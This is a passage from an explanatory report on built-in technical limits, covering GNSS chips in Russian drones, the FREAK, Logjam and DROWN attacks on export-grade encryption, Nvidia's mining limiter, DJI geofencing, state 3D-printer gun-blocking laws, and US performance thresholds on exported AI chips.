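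Andrew McQuillan, a drone security consultant in London, suggested a different built-in limit to CBS News. Russian drones use GLONASS, Russia's equivalent of GPS, and he proposed that chipmakers remove it from their chips, as some already had. He thought the drones would still fly but be much less accurate. When CBS News asked whether u-blox could do this, its marketing director, Sven Etzold, answered "I believe in theory, yes" and said the company would have to look into it.

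The idea has some appeal because it would remove one useful function and leave the rest of the product alone. But the GPS Innovation Alliance, an industry group, told CBS News that the chips combine signals from several systems to improve accuracy, so honest customers would lose some accuracy too. A drone could still use the open signals from GPS, the European Galileo or the Chinese BeiDou, although jamming one of them becomes more worthwhile when the receiver has fewer others to fall back on. The change would also apply only to new chips from makers who agreed to it. Ukrainian authorities counted at least six American firms making GLONASS-compatible chips, and other makers are in countries that don't want to help.

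### What u-blox's contract could do

The same modules were also restricted by use. u-blox (2023) states that since 2002 its policy has barred the use of its products in weapons and weapon systems, including systems that identify targets. Its conditions of sale bind customers to this restriction, and distributors must accept it by contract. After the invasion in February 2022, the company stopped all sales to Russia, Belarus and the occupied parts of Ukraine, whatever the purpose. It later stopped selling to the other members of the Eurasian Economic Union, a free-trade zone that includes Russia.

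The policy left room to argue that a reconnaissance drone such as the Orlan-10 was not a weapon, because it carries a camera and no bomb. On 20 December 2022 u-blox closed this gap by banning its modules from military drones of any kind, as GPS World's *U-blox bans the use of its GNSS modules in war* reported.

The contract reached a use that no speed limit could reach, but the company had no way of seeing that use. It suggests four ways in which its parts may have got into the drones:

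- Somebody bought them before the sanctions.
- Customers sold surplus stock to brokers in countries that do not apply the sanctions.
- Smugglers took them into Russia.
- Somebody removed them from other products.

The company points out that several billion satellite receivers of all makes are in use in e-scooters, e-bikes, cars and construction machines, and that people can take them out and reuse them. In that case, every party to the contract may have kept to its terms, and whoever finally installs the chip has probably not signed one.

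Etzold admitted that u-blox could not be "100% sure" that its distributors were not selling to Russian companies. He said the firm had forced some offenders to stop selling its chips but could not give an example. CBS News also saw recent customs forms showing that European and American parts had reached Russia through distributors in other countries. According to Etzold, the parts were not under embargo, so u-blox was applying a stricter rule than the law required, without a customs service's powers to enforce it.

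Neither restriction kept the module out of the drones. The threshold measured the wrong thing, and although the contract covered the right one, nobody could observe it. The contract did give u-blox grounds to cut off a distributor without waiting for a change in the law. It probably also raised the price that Russian buyers paid, though no figures show by how much.

Russian weapons have continued to contain foreign parts. AFP's *Western parts found in Russian drones, missiles* (2025) reports President Volodymyr Zelensky's statement that the 549 drones and missiles Russia fired in one night in October 2025 contained 102,785 foreign-made components, or about 187 each. He named Switzerland as a source of microcontrollers for drones. *Geran-4’s On-Board Computer* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian military magazine Militarnyi, reports that American companies made more than three-quarters of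 the components in the computer of the jet-powered Geran-4. The Ukrainian government campaigns for tighter sanctions, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. Its counts also include Chinese parts and simple converters that no rule was likely to stop. But investigators have the wreckage, and u-blox does not dispute that its modules were in it.

The satellite receiver also matters less than it did, since Ukraine jams the signals. *Ukraine finds US-made navigation sensor inside Russia's new jet-powered drone* (Katola, 2026) reported that Ukrainian intelligence had found a sensor in the Geran-4 that reduces the drift of its gyroscopes. Three weeks later, *Ukraine finds Russia's Geran drones fitted with a compass* (Katola, 2026) reported that Russia had begun fitting Geran drones with magnetometers, electronic compasses that satellite jamming does not affect. Cheap sensors now partly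 make up for a jammed receiver, much as a cheap satellite receiver made up for poor gyroscopes in the 1990s. Such substitution could weaken a limit on one component even if the limit measured the right thing.

### Three attacks on old encryption modes

The rule limiting the strength of exported encryption ended in January 2000, but the weaker export modes remained in software. Even TLS 1.0, the 1999 successor to SSL, included them. In 2015 and 2016 researchers published three attacks showing that these modes were still dangerous. Most people who had considered them had thought they were harmless leftovers, because up-to-date browsers no longer requested them.

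The first, called FREAK, became public on 3 March 2015. The attacker must be on the network between a browser and a website. When the browser asks for a secure connection, the attacker changes the request to ask for export mode. If the server still supports that mode, it replies with a temporary 512-bit public key. A browser that never asked for such a key should reject it, but bugs in several widely used programs made browsers accept it. Breaking the key took about seven hours on rented computers and cost about $100, according to *FREAK Attack*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. Many servers reused a temporary key for days because making new ones is slow, so an attacker who broke one could use it against many visitors.

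Logjam followed in May 2015. It has the same outline but attacks a different way of agreeing on a key, called Diffie-Hellman, in which both computers do arithmetic with a shared prime number. Export mode limited the prime to 512 bits. This time the browser was not at fault. The server signs its message to prove who sent it, but the signed part does not include the mode, so a browser cannot tell an export-grade reply from a normal one with a short prime. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team made the attack practical. Most of the computation needed to break such an exchange depends only on the prime, and 92 per cent of the vulnerable popular sites used one of two primes. After a week of computing on each of the two, the team could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

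DROWN, announced on 1 March 2016, is the strangest of the three because the victim's browser never uses a weak mode. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that exploits SSL version 2, a 1995 protocol whose export mode kept only 40 bits of each key secret. An attacker records about 1,000 modern, properly encrypted connections to a server, then sends altered pieces of them to any machine that still accepts SSL version 2 and holds the same private key. That machine's replies leak information, and after some 40,000 attempts the attacker can decrypt one of the recorded connections, which might contain a password.

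DROWN required about 2^50 trial decryptions, which took less than eight hours on rented machines and cost $440. If the trials were equally hard, the graphics computer that broke a 40-bit key at MIT in 1996 would have needed about 43 years to do as many. Keys of that length had kept getting easier to break in the 16 years since the government withdrew the 40-bit cap.

### How many sites were exposed

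After FREAK was announced, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) tested every secure web server on the public internet daily. The teams that reported the other two attacks made similar scans. In the table, "trusted" servers have a certificate that ordinary browsers accept, and popular sites are those ranked in the top million.

| Attack and date of scan | Popular sites | Trusted servers | All secure web servers |
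|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, 3 March 2015 | 9.6% | 36.7% | 26.3% |
| FREAK, 10 March 2015 | 8.5% | 6.5% | 11.8% |
| Logjam, early 2015 | 8.4% | 3.4% | not given |
| DROWN, 1 March 2016 | 25% | 22% | 33% |
| DROWN, 26 March 2016 | 15% | 16% | 28% |

The shares for DROWN are high because many organisations use the same private key on several machines. Only 17 per cent of secure web servers accepted SSL version 2 themselves, but 33 per cent either accepted it or shared a key with a machine that did, often a neglected mail server.

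Sites exposed to FREAK included those of the White House, the American tax authority and the NSA, as well as the FBI's page for public tips, according to *Attack of the week* (2015), a post on the cryptographer's blog Cryptography Engineering. The NSA does not keep secrets on its public website, so the direct danger there was slight. Adrian's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* reports that 18 per cent of 1.2 million page loads at a test site in the days after the announcement came from vulnerable software. The figure is rough because people worried enough to visit a test site are not a fair sample, and some had already installed a fix.

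These percentages measure exposure, not theft. DROWN's discoverers had no reason to believe that anyone had used it before they published. But an attacker secretly reading traffic would not have announced it, so the damage could range from none to substantial.

### Who kept the weak modes alive

The researchers blamed the export rules. Adrian and colleagues made this point under the heading "Don't deliberately weaken cryptography". Officials had chosen key sizes that only the NSA could break, but after two decades of better computers and mathematics, many others could break them too. Aviram and colleagues noted that the rules had weakened three kinds of encryption and that each had now led to a serious attack. They expected some servers to stay vulnerable for years. In his retrospective, Adrian added that the internet has no reliable way to give people different encryption according to their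 nationality, as the export rules had required. He also conceded that weakened encryption differs from a backdoor and is arguably less intrusive.

Others blamed poor maintenance, since the restrictions had been gone for 15 years and anyone could have deleted the old modes in that time. Readers commenting under Schneier on Security's *FREAK* (2015) pointed out that LibreSSL, a pared-down version of the most common encryption library, was safe because its programmers had removed the old code, and that Firefox's library had dropped it long before. One added that experts had been telling administrators for years to turn off SSL version 2. In *FREAK attack*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Leichter (2015) blamed both the deliberate weakening and the failure to remove it. He wrote that holes left for "good governments" are open to others as well, and that programmers should assume that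 "nothing ever really goes away".

The figures for FREAK partly support the housekeeping view. The share of trusted servers that were vulnerable fell from 36.7 to 6.5 per cent in a week, largely, it seems, because a few content delivery networks, which host copies of other firms' websites, changed their settings. Those who ran the most servers evidently found it easy to switch the modes off, but had had no reason to do so before.

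The modes also stayed on for reasons other than carelessness. The conventional advice, as in the 1990s, had been to support every cipher. Mail servers were especially permissive, and 28 per cent of those on the main port for mail between servers still accepted SSL version 2. Their operators reasoned that bad encryption was better than none, since a mail server that cannot agree on a cipher usually sends the message unencrypted. A bug in the widely used OpenSSL library also made some servers accept old ciphers even after an administrator had disabled them.

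Besides adding weak settings, the export rules made the software more complicated, because one protocol had to support both strong and weak modes. FREAK and Logjam both work by confusing one mode with the other. Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted its rules before Netscape drafted version 3 of SSL. Good maintenance would have ended the danger by about 2005, but without the export rules there would have been no weak modes to remove. Officials could also have predicted the neglect, because old software stays in use everywhere. When a limit is safe only if thousands of strangers remove it promptly, the original decision should take into account the risk that they won't.

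The GPS limit has lingered in much the same way, but it has harmed hardly anyone, partly because its effect is easy to notice. When a receiver stops working at 18,000 metres, its owner sees the position disappear, whereas an encryption mode with a short key appears to work normally while failing to protect anything. The GPS limit also affects only the receiver that has it, and a balloonist who dislikes it can buy a different model. Encryption takes two computers, and each depends on what the other will accept. In March 2016, people with fully updated browsers could do nothing practical to protect themselves against DROWN, because the weakness was on the server, and sometimes on a mail server they had never contacted.

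## Limits on graphics cards, drones and 3D printers, 2013 to 2026

The American chip maker Nvidia announced on 18 February 2021 that its next graphics card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would run games at full speed but mine Ethereum, then the second most valuable cryptocurrency, at about half speed. Gamers could not find cards in the shops because cryptocurrency miners were buying them, and Nvidia wanted to make the new card unattractive to miners. Neither export law nor a central bank had any part in the limit. From May 2021, cards with this limit carried the label "Lite Hash Rate".

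### Recognising a workload

Cryptocurrency miners run numbers through a fixed calculation, called a hash, and the first to get a result below a target receives new coins. Each result is effectively random, so a miner's expected income is proportional to the number of hashes it computes per second, called the hash rate. Halving the hash rate halves expected income.

A graphics chip receives instructions to do arithmetic and move data. These don't include the program's purpose, which has to be inferred from the pattern of instructions. Ethereum mining was easy to recognise because its pattern was fixed and unusual. Each hash needed 64 reads of 128 bytes from unpredictable places in a data set of more than four gigabytes. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, the RTX 3090, a faster card without the limit, managed 121 million hashes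 per second. That is roughly a terabyte of reads every second. A game also uses a lot of memory, but it mixes the reads with drawing work that changes from frame to frame.

Nvidia said its software looked for specific attributes of the Ethereum algorithm, but did not publish which ones. Part of the check was in the driver, the software through which a computer's operating system controls the card. Users can replace a driver in a few minutes, so a check there would have been weak on its own. Company spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo said the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*.

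When the card detected mining, it slowed down rather than stopping. This was sensible because the detector could be wrong. If it mistook a scientist's simulation for mining, the simulation would take longer but still finish.

In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), Nvidia said the limit was meant to get its gaming cards to gamers. It also introduced a separate line of cards for professional miners, dividing the market in two. It was unclear whether the mining cards were good value. The fastest, the 90HX, did 86 million hashes per second on 320 watts, whereas the RTX 3080, a gaming card, did 98 million on 224 watts. The mining card therefore used about 60 per cent more electricity per hash, and AnandTech thought it would make financial sense only at around $600. Miners could also sell used gaming cards to gamers, but a card that cannot run games has few second-hand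 buyers.

Nvidia did not limit the cards it had already sold, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*. Slowing them through a driver update would have taken away performance that customers had paid for, and it probably would not have worked, since miners could have kept their old drivers.

### How the mining limit failed

The first gap appeared a day after the announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* reported that an early card tested by a YouTuber mined other cryptocurrencies at full speed. At $7 a day, a card with a list price of $329 would pay for itself in 47 days, before electricity. A broader detector could have covered more coins, but there are many mining algorithms, people invent new ones, and ordinary programs use hashes too.

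In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally removed its own limit on the RTX 3060 by publishing a test driver that let the card mine Ethereum at full speed. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. Before that explanation was widely known, Windows Central's *Did NVIDIA just give up on slowing the RTX 3060 down* asked whether the company had changed its mind. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies. The checks between driver, chip and firmware did not block it because it was a genuine Nvidia driver. Engineers need a way to switch a limit off while they test a product, and anyone who gets a copy of the test version can switch it off too.

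Nvidia could not recall the leaked driver, so it changed the cards. Those shipped from mid-May 2021 had a revised limit and required a newer driver, so the leaked one did not work with them. The board maker Gigabyte listed its new cards as revision 2.0, according to HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief*. Nvidia also extended the limit to new copies of its faster cards. RTX 3060s bought between February and May could still use the leaked driver.

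The second version of Nvidia's limit on mining speed lasted about a year. During 2021, developers of mining software got limited cards back to about 70 per cent of full speed. In February 2022, hackers who had broken into Nvidia's network demanded that the company remove the limit. That May, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most models.

Four months later, on 15 September 2022, Ethereum replaced mining with proof of stake, a system in which people who have deposited coins take turns approving transactions. The new system did not need graphics cards, so the largest source of mining demand for them disappeared overnight.

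It is unclear whether the limit got more cards to gamers. Prices stayed well above list price through 2021, when the limit was strongest, and fell in 2022 as cryptocurrencies lost value. The limit may have kept prices from rising further, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the swings in cryptocurrency prices.

Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining is the nearest precedent for a chip that detects a forbidden kind of computation, an idea that has since come up for AI chips. Nvidia had the advantages of controlling the chip, the firmware and the driver, and of having to recognise only one well-documented algorithm. But miners had money at stake every day, and they could see at once from the hash rate on the screen whether an attempt to get round the limit had worked. Someone trying to get round a limit with a hidden or delayed effect would learn much less from each failure.

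### A map inside a drone

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for consumer drones, used geofencing to limit where its drones could fly. DJI (2025) dates the system to 2013. EurAsian Times' *Beijing Removes “Geo-Fencing” From DJI Drones In The U.S* dates it to 2015, after a DJI drone crashed on the White House lawn.

The technique is called geofencing. A drone already uses GPS to hold its position, so geofencing needs no extra sensor. In the version Fortune (2015) described, the software compared the drone's position with a map of no-fly zones. It warned the pilot through a phone app when the drone was near a zone and stopped the drone at the boundary.

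Unlike the GPS limit, which used two fixed numbers, DJI's geofence needed a map that could change daily. Airports don't move, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, also closes areas for a few hours or days around wildfires and sports events. In September 2015 a drone crashed into the stands at the US Open tennis tournament. DJI worked with a start-up called AirMap to add these temporary closures and made the update mandatory in the United States and Europe that December. A rival, 3D Robotics, introduced its own geofence.

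Many people had good reasons to fly inside the zones, such as firefighters, surveyors and engineers inspecting a runway. A map cannot tell them from trespassers, so DJI sorted its zones by risk and offered unlocks:

- In warning zones the app showed a message and the pilot could carry on. Esri's *Unlock DJI No-Fly Zones in Site Scan Flight for ArcGIS*, a help page for drone-mapping software, confirms that these needed no unlocking.
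- In authorisation zones a pilot with a verified account could unlock the drone personally. A phone number or payment card was enough for verification, so DJI could identify the pilot if something went wrong.
- In restricted zones, such as the area around a major airport's runways, the pilot had to apply to DJI and show permission to fly there. The most sensitive places, including central Washington, were not open to self-unlocking at all.

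DJI approved particular pilots to fly in particular places at particular times. These exceptions were narrower than those made by the central banks, which had released approved pictures of banknotes, or by the American government, which had approved particular websites for strong encryption. They also took more work, because DJI, a private company, had to read permits and decide who could fly, often for people the aviation authority had already approved.

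### Why DJI replaced the block with a warning

On 13 January 2025 DJI stopped blocking flights in restricted zones in the United States. It replaced its own map in its apps with the FAA's data, and the old restricted zones became "enhanced warning zones", where the pilot sees an alert and can dismiss it. Pilots no longer need DJI's permission to fly there, though they still need the FAA's.

DJI said the change put responsibility on the drone's operator, as aviation rules do, and matched the aims of the FAA's Remote ID rule. Under that rule, most drones broadcast their identity and position in flight so that police can find the pilot. Remote ID helps police punish an illegal flight afterwards, whereas a built-in limit prevents it. Remote ID doesn't block honest pilots' flights, but it won't stop anyone who doesn't expect to get caught.

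The company also maintained that its system had "always been an educational – not an enforcement – tool", in a statement that the film-equipment site Newsshooter published. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier design, which enforced a restriction by preventing drones from entering airports.

Another explanation is political. *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*, an article on the German technology site heise online, raised the possibility that DJI no longer wanted to help protect American airspace when the US government was restricting imports of its drones. This is probably not the main reason, because DJI had made the same change in Britain, Belgium, France and Germany in January 2024, and in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June. The remaining countries under the EU's aviation safety agency followed in January 2025. More likely, DJI made the change because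 official maps and Remote ID had become available and it no longer wanted the work and complaints that came with policing airspace.

Still, the timing was bad. On 9 January, four days before the change, a DJI drone hit an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires and put a hole in its wing. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) asked whether some pilots could be trusted to follow the rules, and EurAsian Times pointed out that drones could now fly over the White House. DroneXL (2025), a trade site, noted that operators now bore more of the responsibility. However, the collision is weaker evidence for hard blocks than it seemed, because it happened while the old system was still running.

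No American rule had ever required geofencing, so DJI did not need the FAA's approval to remove it. A maker can remove a voluntary limit whenever it wants, and because DJI controlled the app, one update could change drones that people had bought years before. GPS receiver makers, by contrast, still include an altitude cut-off that current American law does not require.

The staggered dates in Europe offer a way to test whether the hard blocks worked. If they did, reports of drones near airports should have risen in Germany and France from early 2024 but not yet in Spain or Italy. The comparison would have to allow for changes in the number of drones and in how readily pilots and airports report sightings, but it would be much better evidence than a single collision.

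### Printers that would refuse gun parts

Most makers of 3D printers have not voluntarily built in limits, and some American states are now trying to require them. The printers build objects from thin layers of material, usually plastic, and people have used them to make guns since 2013. Homemade guns usually have no serial number, so police cannot trace them, and campaigners call them "ghost guns". The issue became prominent after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in New York in 2024. Police say the weapon was probably 3D-printed.

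The size of the problem with printed guns is uncertain. American police reported about 1,600 privately made guns to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, but Fortune (2026) notes that these figures do not separate printed guns from those assembled from kits. Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group behind the bills, says that recoveries of printed guns rose by 1,000 per cent between 2020 and 2024, though a percentage that large can come from a small starting number.

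The number of ghost guns of all kinds that California police recovered rose to nearly 11,000 in 2021, then fell by 23 per cent over the next two years, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026), a staff analysis of the state's bill. California began to restrict kits and unfinished parts in 2022. The total could fall even as printed guns become more common if printing is replacing kits as kits become harder to buy.

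To print an object, a user loads a digital model into a program called a slicer, which cuts the model into layers and writes instructions for each. The printer's firmware then carries out the instructions. Everytown (2025), a report published that July, called for action on printed guns. It proposed gun detection in the slicer, in the online services that manage printers, and in the firmware, according to Fabbaloo's *Why US States Are Pursuing 3D Printer Gun-Detection Laws*, an article on a trade site.

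A few companies had already acted on their own. Thingiverse, a design-sharing website, began detecting and removing gun files, according to ABC7 New York's *Gov. Hochul proposes first-of-its-kind legislation to prevent 3D printers from manufacturing guns*. Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, wrote to printer companies asking for similar help. The bills target printers because deleting a file from one website does not stop people from printing copies found elsewhere.

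### Three bills and their fate

Lawmakers in Washington state, New York and California considered such bills in 2026. The table shows where each one stood in early December.

| State | Measure | Status | When printers would have to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | House Bill 2321 | died in committee, 12 March 2026 | from July 2027, had it passed |
| New York | Part C of budget bill S. 9005-C | law since 27 May 2026 | one year after the state issues rules, so about 2029 |
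| California | AB 2047 | law since 26 September 2026 | one year after the state issues standards, so 2030 or later on the full timetable |

Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026), the most abrupt of the proposals, would have applied to every 3D printer made or sold in the state from July 2027, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50 (2026). The legislature instead passed a companion bill, House Bill 2320, which regulates how printers are used rather than the printers themselves. It is aimed at people who intend to make illegal guns and barely affects ordinary printing, according to Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*. The governor signed it on 24 March.

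New York's law, in the New York State Senate's *S. 9005--C* (2026), bans the sale of any 3D printer without "blocking technology". A printer must not start a job until an algorithm has checked that the file would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The law's definition of a printer covers computer-controlled milling machines, which cut shapes out of metal. Licensed gunsmiths can buy an unrestricted machine if they also hold a federal licence and the attorney general confirms both licences in writing.

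The ban depends on a working group of experts finding that blocking is technologically feasible. State agencies had 90 days to convene the group, which then has a year to recommend standards. If it reports that blocking is not feasible, the state does not have to issue any rules until the group changes its mind. Otherwise the state has nine months to write them, and the ban starts a year later. If every step takes the maximum time, the ban will start in May 2029.

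The same New York act regulates the machine itself in the case of 3D printers, but for drones it regulates the pilot, making it a crime to fly in certain harmful ways, such as knowingly interfering with an emergency response.

The final text of California's bill is weaker than the June version. The June version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026), set fixed dates and would have banned unapproved printers from December 2029. It let officials seek up to $25,000 per violation and made it a misdemeanour to disable the blocking in order to make guns. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), has none of these provisions. Instead, the state's Justice Department must check every quarter from July 2027 whether ASTM International, a body that writes technical standards, has published one for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows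 that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to write its own requirements, and the ban takes effect a year later. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

The Public Safety committee's staff received information suggesting that ASTM would publish a few months before September 2028. On that schedule, the ban might not start until 2031.

### Why a gun part is harder to recognise than a banknote

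New York's scheme works much like banknote detection. In both, the product checks each job against reference material from a public authority before starting, and does not run it if they match. The state may keep a library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer makers and software firms, much as the central banks distribute their detector.

In the comments on Schneier's post *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026), one reader cited colour copiers as a precedent for built-in limits on 3D printers. Another replied that there are a limited number of currencies but a huge number of ways to make a bullet fire. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, made the same point: "Firearms aren't a highly specific design like paper currency".

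A counterfeit note has to look real enough to fool a shopkeeper, so any change big enough to escape a detector may also make the note look fake. A gun part only has to work, so its designer can change anything that does not affect its function.

A matching program has to measure how close a submitted shape is to the shapes in the library and refuse it if it is too close. Loosening the match to catch slightly altered gun parts also makes the program block harmless objects. Barros Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* (Syracuse Law Review), mentions pipes and hooks as common prints that resemble gun parts. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, gives the example of a hand drill, which is shaped somewhat like a pistol. Blocking drills would inconvenience users, but if the program allows them, people may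 design guns that look like drills.

Central banks avoided this trade-off by putting a hidden mark in their banknotes. This would not work for guns, because people who share gun files have no reason to mark them. The library helps only with designs officials have already seen, so a new design would get through until someone added it and the printers received the update.

A check is also harder to enforce on 3D printers than in Photoshop, which is a closed program from one company. Many 3D printers run open-source firmware and accept instructions from any slicer, and hobbyists build printers from ordinary parts. A coalition of technology and civil-rights groups told California's senators that anyone could remove the check or build a machine without one. California's June draft offered manufacturers a partial solution, which was to make printers that accept jobs only from a single approved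 slicer. That would make the check harder to avoid, but it would also shut out the independent software that many owners use. The draft also allowed other designs that work with open-source systems, as long as they were equally hard to defeat.

Checking for gun parts in a printer's firmware is difficult because the model has by then become a long list of movements. EFF argues that the printer "follows instructions" without any representation of the finished object. The coalition thought that a printer's small processor could not do this check, and that manufacturers would therefore have to send every job, including toys, spare parts and prototypes, to their own servers for examination. The banknote detector, by contrast, runs on the user's own machine and reports nothing.

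Limits on 3D printing also raise constitutional questions. Courts in the encryption cases of the 1990s treated at least some source code as speech. In 2026 a federal appeals court, ruling on New Jersey's ban on sharing gun files, held that a plaintiff must show that the code expresses something, because code is also functional. The Judiciary committee's staff found it unclear whether requiring printer makers to install blocking software would count as compelled speech. They thought the law would probably survive a challenge based on the right to bear arms, since it regulates the sale of machines.

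### The sponsors' case

Everytown told the California senators that the technology to identify and block gun files "already exists", and that the bill would only make manufacturers use it. The Public Safety committee's staff could not find any performance standards for such algorithms. Both statements can be true, because a program can recognise well-known files even if nobody has measured how often it fails on altered ones. That failure rate is what matters, and the final law delays the ban until it is known.

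Sponsors also replied that the limit need not be perfect. The June draft required detectors to catch modified versions of known files and to receive regular updates, but it expressly barred the state from requiring them to catch everything. California's police chiefs stressed that the bill would not restrict lawful printing. It would also apply before a weapon is made, whereas existing laws punish people afterwards.

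This argument is strongest for young and casual offenders. Everytown's examples include an 18-year-old in San Jose with 27 finished or nearly finished guns in his bedroom and a 14-year-old in Santa Rosa. Barros Farrar reports that supporters are betting that a refusal would discourage most would-be gun makers, even if a determined one could get past it. The central banks apply the same reasoning to amateur counterfeiters.

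Stopping 3D printers from making guns may be harder than stopping scanners from copying banknotes. A student who idly scans a $20 note may never have thought about detectors, but a person who prints a gun has usually found the files through online communities that share and improve them, and those communities could also share an altered file that gets past the block. But preventing a gun matters far more than preventing a fake note, so even a modest success rate might justify considerable inconvenience. Nobody has the figures to settle this, because no state has yet required a printer to block anything.

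If either ban takes effect, it will probably affect printers sold in other states. Barros Farrar expects manufacturers to build the software into printers for all markets because New York and California are too large to ignore. The export rules once weakened the encryption sold to Americans in a similar way. Neither ban would affect printers that people already own or the parts for building new ones. The coalition that opposed California's bill told the California Senate Committee on Public Safety that blocking would be ineffective and easy to bypass. New York's working group and ASTM's committee now have to decide whether blocking is feasible. If they find that it is not, neither ban has to take effect.

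## Performance limits on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

American officials limited how much arithmetic an exported AI chip can do, whatever the arithmetic is for. Unlike a 3D printer that blocks gun parts, these chips don't have to detect what their owners are using them for.

Computers train AI models by multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Graphics chips do similar calculations to draw video games, so they also work well for AI, and Nvidia now sells much faster versions for data centres. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to send the fastest ones to China, and it normally refused. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a revision by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that officials feared models trained on these chips would help China to design weapons, plan military operations and run surveillance.

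Nvidia responded by making weaker versions for the Chinese market. The limits are simple, since the company switches off part of the chip or slows its connections before selling it. Unlike the gaming cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, these chips don't check what they are computing, so they have no detector to fool.

### Counting the arithmetic

Officials rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

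TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second × length of the numbers in bits

In a multiply-accumulate step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets count each step as two operations. It includes the length of the numbers in bits because most chips can do about twice as many operations a second on numbers half as long, and a maker could otherwise choose whichever length gave the lower score. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts.

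The formula uses the theoretical maximum speed that the maker advertises, which real programs rarely reach. It leaves out the higher speeds that makers also advertise for tables full of zeros, which a chip can skip.

The 2022 rule required a licence for a chip that had a TPP of 4,800 or more and could also exchange data quickly with other chips. The threshold for data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, and slow links leave fast chips idle.

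In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed criterion and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density criterion, a buyer could have matched the power of restricted chips by buying more, smaller ones. The table shows the new rule's two tiers for data-centre chips going to China.

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needed |
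|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | a licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 to 4,799 | 5.92 or more | a licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 to 5.91 | to notify the bureau and wait 25 days for any objection |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | 3.2 to 5.91 | to notify the bureau and wait 25 days for any objection |

The rules were looser for gaming chips. Chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800, whatever their density, and above that line exporters only had to file a notification.

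### One gaming card and its export version

Nvidia's fastest gaming card of 2022, the RTX 4090, has 512 tensor cores. Each core completes 128 multiply-accumulate steps on 16-bit numbers per clock tick, and the clock runs at up to 2.52 billion ticks a second. The card can therefore complete 512 × 128 × 2.52 billion, or about 165 trillion, steps a second. Its TPP is twice that figure in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of 16, which gives about 5,285, or 10 per cent over the threshold.

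At the end of 2023 Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090D for China. It has the same chip and clock speed as the RTX 4090, but only 456 working tensor cores. It can do 147 trillion multiply-add operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 4,707, 2 per cent below the US export threshold of 4,800. Nvidia said the card was about 5 per cent slower in games.

Both cards have a chip of about 609 square millimetres, so the 4090D has a performance density of 7.7. A data-centre chip with the same numbers would need an export licence, and the 4090D is exempt only because Nvidia sells it for games. The exemption depends on the maker's intention, as some of the old rules on GPS receivers did. Nvidia's licence for its gaming drivers forbids most uses in data centres, but it relies on customers to comply, and Nvidia can't easily see who doesn't.

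The formula also leaves out memory. By 2025, workshops in China were refitting 4090 cards with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. This let the cards run larger AI models without changing their TPP.

Nvidia targeted AI more precisely with its next export card, the RTX 5090D of 2025. The card kept the gaming hardware of the full 5090, but Nvidia cut its AI arithmetic by about 29 per cent, which again brought the TPP to just under 4,800. Gamers lost little, so the limit mostly affected AI, the use that concerned officials.

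### Designing to the line

The data-centre chips followed the rules just as closely. These figures come from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Market | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | worldwide at first | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 |
| A800 (2022) | China | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 |
| H100 (2022) | outside China | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 |
| H800 (2023) | China | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 |
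| H20 (2024) | China | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 |

Nvidia's A100 met or slightly exceeded every threshold. Its total processing performance was 4,992 against a threshold of 4,800, its interconnect bandwidth was 600 GB/s against 600, and its performance density was 6.0 against 5.92. Officials seem to have set the thresholds with the A100 in mind.

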